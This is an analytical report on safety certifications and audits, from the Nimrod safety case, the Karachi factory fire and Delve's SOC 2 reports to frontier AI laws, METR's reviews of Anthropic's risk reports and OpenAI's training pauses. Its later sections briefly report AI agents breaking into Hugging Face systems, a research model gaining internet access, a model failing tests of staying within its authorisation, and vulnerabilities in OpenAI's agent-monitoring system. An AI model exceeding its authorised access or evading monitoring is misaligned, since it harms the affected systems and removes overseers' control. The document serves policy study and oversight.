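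BAE Systems responded that the cause of the accident "will never finally be determined", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. Most of the wreckage did disappear before anyone could examine it, though investigators had photographs and recovered recording equipment. But the case against the signers doesn't depend on the cause of the fire, because they signed off a list full of open hazards.

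Haddon-Cave also concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the loss. It would very probably have identified the hazard. The ministry would then have had to pay for a repair or restrict the aircraft's use, at a time when its logistics organisation was trying to cut costs by 20% and the Nimrod's replacement was running late.

Haddon-Cave listed a dozen faults in military safety cases generally, not just the Nimrod's. Consultants who might never have seen the aircraft wrote long documents, partly to justify their invoices, and their secretaries prepared some of them. Auditors checked the process and ignored the substance. The earlier inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash had heard similar criticisms of railway safety cases, including a former inspector's complaint that audits tended to "chase paper trails". Haddon-Cave did not count how many military safety cases had these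 faults, so we can't tell from his list how common they were.

He recommended keeping safety cases but changing who wrote them. He wanted the ministry to stop outsourcing them and give a major role to the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. Nobody at the Nimrod's home base had helped to write its safety case, and very few people there knew it existed. He also wanted the documents shortened and renamed "risk cases", so that writers would look for ways the aircraft could fail instead of arguing that it was safe.

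The old defence standard had required a "compelling, comprehensive and valid" case, but people had signed cases that fell short of it. Haddon-Cave proposed "reasonable confirmation" that risks were as low as reasonably practicable, which is less demanding and no more precise. He put more trust in better authors and an independent regulator than in the wording. Defence Equipment & Support, the ministry's procurement arm, says his review led to the creation of the Military Aviation Authority and to far-reaching improvements in safety, though this is the ministry's assessment of its own reforms.

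The London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance* compares the Nimrod's safety case to a butcher's food-safety plan. According to the plan, the meat cooled faster than was physically possible. The plan also left out bought-in products, which the butcher mishandled, causing an outbreak of disease. The inspectors missed both faults, although they could have disproved the cooling claim in an afternoon with a thermometer. The plan contained little of the inside knowledge that Coglianese and Lazer expect firms to use.

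### The factory in Karachi

On 11 September 2012, a fire at the Ali Enterprises clothing factory in Karachi, Pakistan, killed more than 250 workers. The building had barred windows and only one open exit. Three weeks earlier, the factory had received a certificate to SA8000, a standard for working conditions. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Inspectors Certified Pakistani Factory as Safe Before Disaster*, the certificate covered nine areas, including health and safety, child labour and minimum wages.

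Social Accountability International (SAI) wrote SA8000 but left factory inspections to certification bodies, which were accredited by a related organisation, Social Accountability Accreditation Services (SAAS). One of these bodies, the Italian company RINA, issued the certificate on 20 August. The Clean Clothes Campaign's *Time line for the Ali Enterprises case* says that RINA never visited the factory and left the inspection to a subcontractor, RI&CA, which carried out its audits in June and July. RI&CA had no accreditation from SAAS and was known for approving an unusually large share of the factories it audited in Pakistan. The campaign group sides with the workers, but its account is easy to believe, since putting its name to a local firm's work would have cost RINA much less than sending its own staff.

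RINA replied that the audit was satisfactory and that the factory met the standard at the time. It said photographs taken after the fire showed that conditions had changed substantially in the two months since the audit.

One worker's testimony suggests how conditions could have changed so quickly. Aleem Ahmed, who had worked at the factory for five years, told the Clean Clothes Campaign that managers put up fire extinguishers only on the days when auditors came. If he is right, an honest inspector could have recorded the correct number of extinguishers and still certified a dangerous building. Managers can also unlock doors for a day. Barred windows are harder to hide, but an inspector might accept them if there are enough usable exits, so the result could depend heavily on which doors were open during the audit.

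A safety certificate can't rule out a fire, whether accidental or deliberate. It should, however, give some assurance that people can get out.

The German discount chain KiK, which bought jeans from the factory, also relied on inspections. KiK's *Factory Fire in Karachi* (2014) says that an independent firm audited the factory four times "until no fire safety findings were left", most recently in December 2011. The earlier audits must have found faults. The factory may have repaired them, or its managers may have learned what to show the auditors, and the list of findings would have shrunk in either case.

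The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Pakistan* (2020) presents the argument that certification left the owners and KiK with no incentive to make the factory safer. The SA8000 certificate was only three weeks old, so it can't have reduced their incentive much. KiK's clean audit is more likely to have done so, because it had been on file for nine months.

After the fire, RINA suspended its SA8000 audits in Pakistan, and SAAS revised the standard, especially on fire safety. New wording would help if the old standard let inspectors pass a building with too few exits. But if managers unlocked the doors only for the audit, the factory would have passed under the new wording too, and an unannounced visit would have helped more.

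### Delve's near-identical reports

Large customers often require a software company to have a SOC 2 report, which gives an accounting firm's opinion on the company's security measures, before they will buy from it. The fuller version, called Type II, also covers whether the measures worked over several months. The company describes its own systems, but the auditor must design the tests and write the conclusions.

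Delve, founded in 2023 by two students who left MIT, sold software that it said could get a company through this process in days. It reached a valuation of $300 million, according to *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) in The Tech, MIT's student newspaper. In December 2025, someone anonymously emailed hundreds of Delve's clients to say that a spreadsheet with links to their draft audit reports had been publicly accessible. The following March, someone at a former client, working with people at other client companies, published an analysis of the leaked files, *Delve* (2026), under the pseudonym DeepDelver.

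Of the 494 SOC 2 reports in the files, 493 contained the same sentence about scanning devices for threats. This is weak evidence by itself, because small software companies often have similar systems and consultants reuse templates. The auditor's sections are stronger evidence, because DeepDelver found identical tests and conclusions in all 259 Type II reports. Some drafts already contained the auditor's verdict while the company's description of itself was still blank.

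All 259 reports also stated that the auditor could not test how the company deleted a departing customer's data, because no customer had left. If 99% of companies keep every customer over such a period, the chance that all 259 would do so is about 7%, and if 95% do, it is roughly one in 600,000. The reports also stated that the auditor did not test cyber insurance because there had been no security incidents, although an auditor can check insurance by asking to see the policy.

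These were drafts, so an auditor could have done the tests later and rewritten the conclusions. DeepDelver alleges that the audit firms signed the drafts without independent checks. The table compares the main allegations with the company's answers.

| DeepDelver's allegation | Delve's answer | What both accounts support |
|---|---|---|
| Delve exposed confidential client reports | Human error made one document public, with links to draft reports | The leak happened, though the two sides disagree about how much it exposed |
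| Delve wrote the auditors' conclusions in advance | The final reports are valid, and its templates are only starting points | Delve supplied templates |
| Audit firms approved reports without checking them | It has removed substandard firms and offers free re-audits | Some firms' work was not good enough |
| Delve gave clients invented evidence, such as minutes of board meetings that never took place | The posts use fabricated claims and screenshots taken out of context | Nothing beyond the existence of the templates |

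The founders called the posts "a targeted cyberattack from a malicious actor, not a whistleblower", The Tech reports. Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed Delve, removed the company from its directory. TechCrunch reported Delve's promises about audit firms and re-audits on 4 April 2026, according to a summary by Observatorio Global UDLAP, a Mexican university's news site. In the same article, the chief executive, Karun Kaushik, admitted that Delve "grew too fast and fell short" of its own standards. Delve's concessions and Y Combinator's decision do not establish fraud, and they are not findings by a court or by the accountants' professional body, whose rules govern SOC 2 reports.

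DeepDelver's account of its own company's behaviour is easier to accept because it is unflattering. Staff adopted Delve's ready-made policies, which they knew were inaccurate, because rewriting them would have taken a week. Delve's software then used the policies to answer customers' security questions, and some of the answers were false. "We kept our mouths shut," DeepDelver writes. Many large customers never looked at the SOC 2 report. Stricter ones asked for a penetration test, in which hired hackers attack a system to find its weaknesses. The company had never had one, and lost several deals while it tried to put its security in order. Like the managers who audited their Chinese suppliers themselves, these customers learned more than the others because they asked for more than the certificate.

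IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that if the certifications are flawed, the companies that relied on them may be legally liable. That would give clients a reason to question an audit that requires almost nothing of them.

The leak also gives a rough idea of frequency, which a disaster inquiry can't do. The repeated text reflects how Delve prepared reports for clients in general, because the 494 reports did not come to light through hacks of those particular companies. It provides no information about Delve's competitors.

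### Fraud, negligence and sincere ritual

More precise wording would do little to stop fraud, because the signer already knows the statement is false. If someone invents the minutes of a board meeting, the minutes are false under any standard, and the way to check is to ask a director whether the meeting took place. Vague wording matters more later, when a prosecutor has to prove the statement false.

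Negligence may be easier to reduce by rewording the form. QinetiQ signed off reports that it had not read. If the form had required the signer to state that he had read the reports and to write down the number of open hazards, he would have had to open them or lie outright, and many people who will sign a page unread will not tell an outright lie. Even the undemanding statement in section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, that an officer "has reviewed the report", would have been an improvement.

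The failure at Ali Enterprises is harder to classify. If managers put up extinguishers only for audits, they deceived the inspectors, though the inspectors may also have been careless. A more clearly worded standard would not have protected the inspectors from a staged visit.

Sincere ritual was probably the main problem in the ministry's Nimrod team, whose members seem to have believed the aircraft was safe. "Tolerable" was vague enough for them to apply it to H73 in good faith. A precise rule that no aircraft may fly with an open fire hazard would have grounded the Nimrod in 2004. But the team could have met that rule in 2005 by rating the hazard tolerable and closing it, as it did anyway. Preventing that would have required a check of the rating by someone who did not assume the aircraft was safe, such as an engineer who maintained it.

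## What AI developers are asked to attest

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require large AI developers to write, publish and follow their own rules for managing catastrophic risk. These rules, which the laws call a "frontier AI framework", explain how the company tests its models for dangerous abilities and what it does if it finds one. None of the three laws requires a developer to state that a model is safe.

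All three cover models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and the framework duty applies to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

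California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois enacted SB 315 in July. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that Illinois acted despite strong opposition from the Trump administration and is the only state to require independent audits of frontier AI developers. The audits begin in 2028.

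### Facts, procedures and judgements

SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires the framework to describe how the developer "approaches" ten topics, including setting risk thresholds, applying safeguards and protecting the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). When it releases a model, a large developer must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results. The table sorts the main duties in the state laws, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and ISO/IEC 42001, the management-system standard for AI.

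| Kind of statement | State laws | EU code | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable fact | A model's release date, languages and intended uses | Whether outside evaluators had the recommended 20 business days | Whether the required documents exist |
| Process attestation | The developer assessed the risks and followed its framework | The company tested the model and brought in outside evaluators | The organisation assesses risks, audits itself and corrects faults |
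| Open judgement | Whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and whether the safeguards are adequate | Whether the remaining risk is acceptable | Whether the management system is "suitable", "adequate" and "effective" |

Whether a reporting deadline applies can depend on the developer's judgement. California gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", and New York and Illinois give them 72 hours. The theft of a model's weights counts as such an incident only if it results in death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get round monitoring counts only if this shows "materially increased catastrophic risk", and the developer is the first to decide whether it does.

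A state can fine a developer for breaking its own framework, which gives the company's lawyers a reason to prefer vague promises. If a company promises to withhold any model that scores above 60% on a weapons test, it breaks that promise by releasing one that scores 61%. If it promises only to "take appropriate measures in light of the results", it could release the same model with little legal risk. A company can also rewrite its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

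By contrast, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a description "in detail". It also creates an office within the state's financial regulator, and that office can write further rules. If the office requires numerical thresholds, frameworks will become easier to enforce. Otherwise, the requirement for detail may only make them longer.

The EU code requires more outside scrutiny. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) explains that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its safety chapter. Meta declined, so it has to show in some other way that it complies with the AI Act, the law behind the code. Signatories must report serious security breaches, including the theft of model weights, within five days. They must also have independent evaluators test new models, with "adequate" access, information and time. "Adequate"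 is vague, but the recommended time is 20 business days.

However, a signatory can skip the outside evaluation if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The company makes this comparison itself, much as a project team can avoid consulting a privacy regulator by rating its own safeguards as sufficient. The code also directs signatories to review regularly whether they have followed their framework and whether it is still adequate, but the company does this review too.

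ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to assess the risks of its AI systems and their possible effects on people and society. The organisation then chooses controls, compares them with a list in the standard and justifies leaving out any on that list. It also sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, so a developer's certificate does not show how much risk the developer accepts.

### Who signs, and what a false statement costs

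| Text | Who signs | Is an officer personally exposed? | Cost of a false statement | What an outsider must check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Nobody; the company publishes | No | Up to $1m per violation | Nothing |
| New York RAISE Act | Nobody; the company publishes | No | Up to $1m, then $3m per later violation | Nothing |
| Illinois SB 315 | The lead auditor signs the audit report | No | Up to $1m, then $3m per later violation, paid by the developer | That the developer met its framework and disclosure duties |
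| EU code | The company signs up to the code | No | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m under the AI Act, whichever is higher, for misleading the regulator | The model's risks, unless an exception applies |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The certification body | No | Loss of the certificate, and ordinary fraud or contract claims | That the management system meets the standard |

These penalties are light compared with the prison terms in section 906 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. For the smallest company covered by SB 53's framework duty, a $1 million penalty is about 0.2% of a year's revenue. New York's original Act allowed much larger penalties, $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports that earlier drafts also required a third-party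 audit, which the final law omits.

However, the state laws are stricter than section 906 in one respect. They ban "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it, and exempt a statement only if it was both made in good faith and reasonable. Sincerely believing an unreasonable statement is a defence for an executive under section 906 but not for a developer under SB 53. SB 53 can therefore penalise sincere carelessness like that of the Nimrod's safety team, but only if the attorney general can show that a belief about a new technology was unreasonable. No one else can sue for these penalties.

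### Following a framework that misses the danger

Suppose a developer commits in its framework to test each new model on 200 biology questions and to add safeguards if the model gets more than 60% right. A model gets 55%. Staff record the score, a committee reviews it, and the developer releases the model without extra safeguards. An auditor who checks whether the developer followed its framework will find the questions, the score and the committee's minutes, and can honestly attest that it did.

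But the 200 questions may cover only textbook knowledge and miss that the model is very good at troubleshooting failed laboratory procedures, which could help someone make a weapon. To discover this, an auditor has to ask whether the test measures the right ability and whether 60% is a sensible limit. Ideally, the auditor would also have specialists try to get dangerous help from the model.

A compliance audit can detect danger only when it comes from breaking the rules. If four out of ten dangerous releases happened because developers ignored their frameworks, and six because the frameworks were poor, a perfect compliance audit would detect at most four. Bromley and Powell call the first kind of failure a gap between policy and practice, and the second a gap between means and ends.

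Four out of ten would still be worth having. A compliance audit would probably have stopped the first Nimrod sign-off, though not the later decision to rate the fire hazard "tolerable".

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) mostly requires the narrower kind of audit. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the Act's section on frameworks and disclosures, describes any material deviations and assesses the company's internal controls. No clause requires the auditor to judge whether the framework is good enough. The auditor may see all "materials" reasonably necessary for the work, but the Act doesn't mention interviewing staff or testing models.

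A more ambitious auditor could also examine the developer's public claims. The same section bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so the auditor arguably has to check compliance with that too. If the developer has publicly called a model low-risk based on the 200 questions, the auditor could ask whether that claim was reasonable. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who wants to be hired again may prefer not to ask. There are some safeguards, since neither is allowed to have a financial interest in the other and the fee can't depend on the findings. However, the Act's penalties apply only to developers, and not to an auditor who signs a careless report.

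The public sees the report only after the developer has redacted it for trade secrets, security and similar reasons. Under the audit clause, the attorney general also receives a redacted copy. Illinois also requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which accountants have had for decades but AI auditors are still developing. The Daily Herald reports that amendments on auditors' qualifications and the content of the audit addressed concerns from several parties, including Anthropic, one of the companies likely to be audited. A developer therefore had a say in what would count as compliance, though that does not mean the amendments weakened the audit.

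### When benefits outweigh a catastrophe

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would require auditors to judge whether the largest developers' safety measures are adequate. It keeps a yearly compliance audit for large developers and adds a second review for those with more than $5 billion of revenue and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years. These companies would have to hire a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department to report, at least every six months, whether their framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation".

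U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines that phrase as enough mitigation for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and magnitude of both. The bill does not say how to combine them. The obvious way is to compare expected values, so that a model passes if

*B > p × H*

where *B* is the expected benefit per year, *p* is the yearly probability of a catastrophe with the safeguards in place and *H* is the harm it would do.

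Suppose a model has expected benefits of $20 billion a year and one possible catastrophe, an epidemic that kills a million people. At $10 million per life, roughly the value US agencies use, the harm is $10 trillion. The model passes if the chance of the epidemic is below one in 500 a year, so the verifier has to know whether the chance is one in 300 or one in 3,000.

Experience can't settle this. If 20 similar models had each run for three years without a catastrophe, the record would still be consistent with a risk of almost 5% a year for each model. Ruling out a risk above 0.2% a year would take about 1,500 years of combined operation without a catastrophe. The verifier would have to estimate the risk from its parts, such as how many people want to cause an epidemic, how much the model helps them, how often its safeguards fail and what else might stop them. Two careful experts could easily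 differ by a factor of ten on each.

The benefits are no easier to estimate, and the developer knows more about them than the verifier does. *B* is also ambiguous, because "anticipated benefits" could mean all the good the model does or only what it adds to existing models. If it means only the added benefit, and customers could get most of the same benefits from a rival, *B* might be $1 billion, and the highest acceptable risk would fall from one in 500 to one in 10,000.

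The test also gives odd results when the numbers are known. A model certain to cause one accident a year that killed 100 people would do $1 billion of harm by the same valuation, so with $20 billion of benefits it would pass. Once a model has passed, the test doesn't require even a cheap safeguard. If the epidemic risk were 0.1% and a $100 million safeguard would halve it, the expected harm would fall by $5 billion, but the company could still leave the safeguard out. The usual British test, that risks should be as low as reasonably practicable, would require it.

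In practice, verifiers would probably not do this calculation. Each would apply for its licence with a plan setting out its benchmarks and methods, and the department would decide whether the plan was adequate. A verifier's signature would then mostly mean that the developer had met those benchmarks. This would still be better than checking the developer against its own rules, because someone else would have chosen the test. But unless the department held all verifiers to a similar standard, developers could look for the one with the easiest benchmarks, as Chinese factories reportedly did with certifiers.

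Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, he argues that AI is hard to measure and changes too fast for fixed rules, so the government should rely on a market of competing verifiers "accountable for real-world outcomes". The bill creates some accountability by requiring the department to revoke a verifier's licence if models it verified turn out to lack acceptable mitigation, unless the verifier had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make.

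That resembles the accuracy bonus in the Gujarat trial, but in Gujarat someone could re-test the chimney within days. If a lenient verifier approved five models that each carried a one-in-500 yearly risk of catastrophe, the chance of going ten years without a catastrophe would still be about 90%. The department would therefore have to judge the verifier by lesser incidents or by repeating some of its tests. The bill would at least make those incidents more visible by requiring developers to report any theft of weights or loss of control, even if nobody was hurt.

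According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office, the bill would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and would override the California, New York and Illinois laws on the matters it covers. In a statement from Rep. Obernolte's office, co-sponsor Scott Peters praises the bill's uniform standards as an alternative to a "fifty-state patch[work]". But uniform standards would prevent states from trying out different kinds of audit.

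The bill is not law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that it was introduced on 23 July and was still pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September. Saxena (2026) reported that month, in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, that none of the AI bills that had cleared committee had reached the House floor.

### One document for the statute and another for the company

Anthropic and OpenAI each publish a document written to comply with the statute, in addition to a voluntary safety policy. Anthropic, for example, has a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and a separate Responsible Scaling Policy, which it first published in 2023, before any of these laws existed.

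Putting a company's legally binding commitments in a separate document from its voluntary policy arguably makes its duties clearer. A voluntary policy mixes firm commitments with plans, research aims and reflections on what the industry should do. If all of it were legally binding, lawyers would probably remove anything the company was not certain to achieve. With two documents, employees and regulators can see which promises the state can enforce, and the company can still state higher aims in its voluntary policy.

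A less favourable reading is that the split is a form of decoupling. The compliance document might contain only what the company already does, while the promises that are harder to keep stay in the policy, which it can drop without a fine. An auditor in Illinois would then check the document that is easier to comply with.

Despite the split, the law still applies to what a developer says about its voluntary policy, because the ban on misleading statements covers anything it says, anywhere, about how it manages catastrophic risk. A company could face a penalty for falsely claiming to follow its voluntary policy, but it could openly abandon the policy without legal penalty.

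A reader can test the two interpretations by comparing the documents. If the voluntary policy says that the company will withhold a model above a certain threshold, and the compliance document has the same threshold, the split has probably made the duty clearer. If the compliance document says only that the company "considers" its test results, the firmer promise is in the voluntary policy, which nobody can enforce. It would also help to know which document staff use when they approve a release.

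### Making executives certify under criminal penalty

Neither the three state laws nor the EU code requires an executive to certify AI safety under criminal penalty. California's rules on privacy assessments require an executive's oath, but SB 53 has nothing similar. The FRONTIER Act's summary mentions criminal liability only for wilful violations of the section on emergency orders.

California came closest in 2024 with SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. Early versions required developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. Opponents, including start-up investors, warned that developers could go to prison over predictions about a technology that nobody fully understood. Wiener replied that perjury requires a deliberate lie, so an honest mistake would not be a crime. He still removed the criminal penalty in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in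 September.

The bill's final version still required a senior officer to sign a compliance statement. The officer would also have had to assess the risk that following the company's own safety protocol would not be enough to prevent critical harm. The later state laws do not require this assessment of the protocol's adequacy.

Both sides had a point about perjury. Wiener was right that an honest signer would have had little to fear, and the few prosecutions under section 906 suggest that even a dishonest signer might have escaped if the statement was vague enough. But an executive who feared prosecution might have signed only statements that lawyers had made impossible to disprove. The threat would have worked best for plain facts, such as whether the company had run a test and what the model scored.

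## The early record of AI frameworks, audits and risk reports

New York City has enforced an AI audit law since July 2023, long before any state regulated catastrophic risk from AI. Local Law 144 covers automated hiring tools, such as software that ranks job applications. An employer may use one only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish information about the audit and tell candidates about the tool.

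### A law that lets employers decide whether it applies

The auditor calculates an "impact ratio" for each sex and racial group by dividing the group's selection rate by that of the group selected most often. If a tool selects 20% of men and 15% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a low ratio and keep using the tool. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the city's rules also let the auditor decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

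For *Null Compliance* (2024), by Lucas Wright, Roxana Muenster and colleagues, student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 published audits and 13 notices to applicants. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a separate count of just 19 audits in the law's first six months.

An employer with no audit on its website may be ignoring the law, or it may not use a hiring tool at all. It may also use one but have decided that its recruiters still make the real decisions, which would put the tool outside the law. The missing audits therefore don't prove that most employers were breaking the law. The investigators could not tell these employers apart, and they called the result "null compliance".

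The same discretion makes the published audits hard to interpret. Nearly all reported ratios above 0.8, the level below which American employment lawyers start to suspect discrimination. Most hiring tools may be fair by this measure, but an employer whose tool scored 0.6 could decide that the law did not apply and publish nothing.

The city's enforcement agency did little to find out. In December 2025, New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli published an audit of the agency's work from July 2023 to June 2025. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that his team reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible breaches, where the agency had found one. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the agency's compliance reviews and handling of complaints. The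 agency had most trouble with employers that had not disclosed their use of AI, which are the ones an inspector most needs to find. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the agency has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

Local Law 144 sets a more precise duty than most in this field, since anyone with the data can recalculate an impact ratio. But it is vague about who has to calculate one, and that was enough to make the results almost impossible to interpret.

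Frontier AI developers have less room to escape this way, because few companies train models of that size and everyone in the industry knows who they are. But they decide for themselves whether a model has crossed one of their own risk thresholds.

### What METR could see at Anthropic

Every few months, Anthropic publishes a risk report on how much catastrophic risk it thinks its models pose. The second, published in August 2026, was 186 pages long. One section covered the risk that AI would speed up AI research so much that people could no longer keep up with it. Anthropic rated this risk as low, while acknowledging that AI had sped up the company's research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

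METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests frontier models, published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on 5 November 2026, after comparing the section with a private version of the report. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought Anthropic had plausibly already crossed its own early-warning threshold.

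The disagreement was about a very small difference. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just under two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

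Anthropic's public statement was consistent with its best estimate, so an executive could have signed it in good faith, but readers would have taken it to mean that the company was safely below the threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

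METR had unusually good access. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's evaluators spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, working as the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time staff. They did about fifteen interviews and saw internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. They did not try out the unreleased models, and had not asked to. Their main conclusion was that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or three times as fast.

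Readers can't check that conclusion. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, including key intermediate measures and details of what might slow progress down. Anthropic's reason was that the material could help other developers move faster. If so, publishing it would have worsened the risk METR was assessing, but a company that just wanted to protect its lead could give the same reason. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts the redactions as a condition of getting a report at all, and wants Congress to subpoena the rest.

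A financial auditor also works from confidential records and publishes little more than an opinion. But PCAOB inspectors can open the auditor's files afterwards, and METR has no such inspector. METR has a weaker protection, which is the right to tell readers that a redaction affected its conclusions.

Anthropic also had some control over the scope. During the review, before METR had reached a conclusion on the matter, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it split its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR's only payment was free use of Anthropic's models, so it did not rely on a fee as Gujarat's pollution auditors did. But it still depends on being invited back, and it acknowledged that it could lose future access by criticising redactions. Bot Mutiny also reports that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this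 conflict reviewed the member's work.

The terms vary from one review to the next. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), writing for METR, assessed a different part of the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but did not, and it redacted nothing.

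### A correct conclusion with poor evidence

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found a different kind of fault in the previous risk report, from February 2026. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research and causing a catastrophe. The argument relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff because the model had become too capable for the usual tests.

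METR (2026) thought the survey was too small, its questions were too coarse and people are poor at answering such questions. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Based on this evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion, but it agreed because of evidence that had emerged since the model's release, including its own tests.

Anyone who signed the February report would therefore have attested to a true statement with inadequate support. Later events would not have exposed the problem, because the model did turn out to be incapable of the research in question. In finance, a restatement at least prompts someone to re-examine the old control report. There was no such prompt here, so someone had to read the argument while it still looked right.

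### Safeguards and thresholds that moved

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists promises that are common in developers' safety frameworks. They include stopping development if dangerous abilities appear before the safeguards are ready, and setting up oversight that holds the company to its commitments. The events of 2026 provide some evidence of how well developers keep such promises, though much of it comes from the developers themselves.

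*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) disclosed that one of the company's safeguards had been missing for eleven months without anyone noticing. The safeguard was a classifier, a program that screens conversations for dangerous content. Because of the gap, Anthropic changed its rating of past chemical and biological risk. The gap affected 133 million conversations with contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

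This is a gap between policy and practice, and the kind of compliance audit Illinois will require is well suited to finding it. In any of the eleven months, an auditor could have sent a forbidden question from a contractor's account and seen whether anything stopped it, without having to judge whether the classifier was "adequate".

METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent three weeks inside OpenAI testing the system that monitors the company's own AI agents, and found several vulnerabilities. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected systems in use, but that METR has not verified this.

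A developer can also change its threshold. Anthropic's threshold for extra protection against new kinds of biological and chemical weapons was once AI that could "significantly help" an attacker. The Next Web reports that it is now AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic says its models may give relevant attackers significant help but don't meet the new threshold.

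The old wording may have been too broad to be useful, since a good search engine significantly helps many people, and the company published the change. But an attestation that no model has crossed the threshold means something different in August than it would have in February, and an auditor who checks only compliance would find nothing wrong.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of Anthropic's board, can demand an outside audit of the risk reports. It had not done so when The Next Web published its article.

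### A model held back and training paused

OpenAI provides the best evidence that a company's internal standards can delay its work. On 18 August 2026 it announced that it had paused some training for two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons. The company's own agents had broken into systems at Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and early evidence suggested that a forthcoming model called Astra might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability.

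OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development for a model that reaches the Critical level, even if the company never plans to release it. A written threshold therefore seems to have slowed OpenAI down before anyone was sure the model had crossed it.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* reports that the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. On 28 September, OpenAI held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had done poorly in tests of whether it kept to what it was authorised to do. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, Associated Press). OpenAI released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

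Also on 28 September, OpenAI announced that it would work towards safety cases for training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation. Rigour on paper would not be enough, since aviation's record includes the Nimrod. OpenAI has since begun to require a review each time a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

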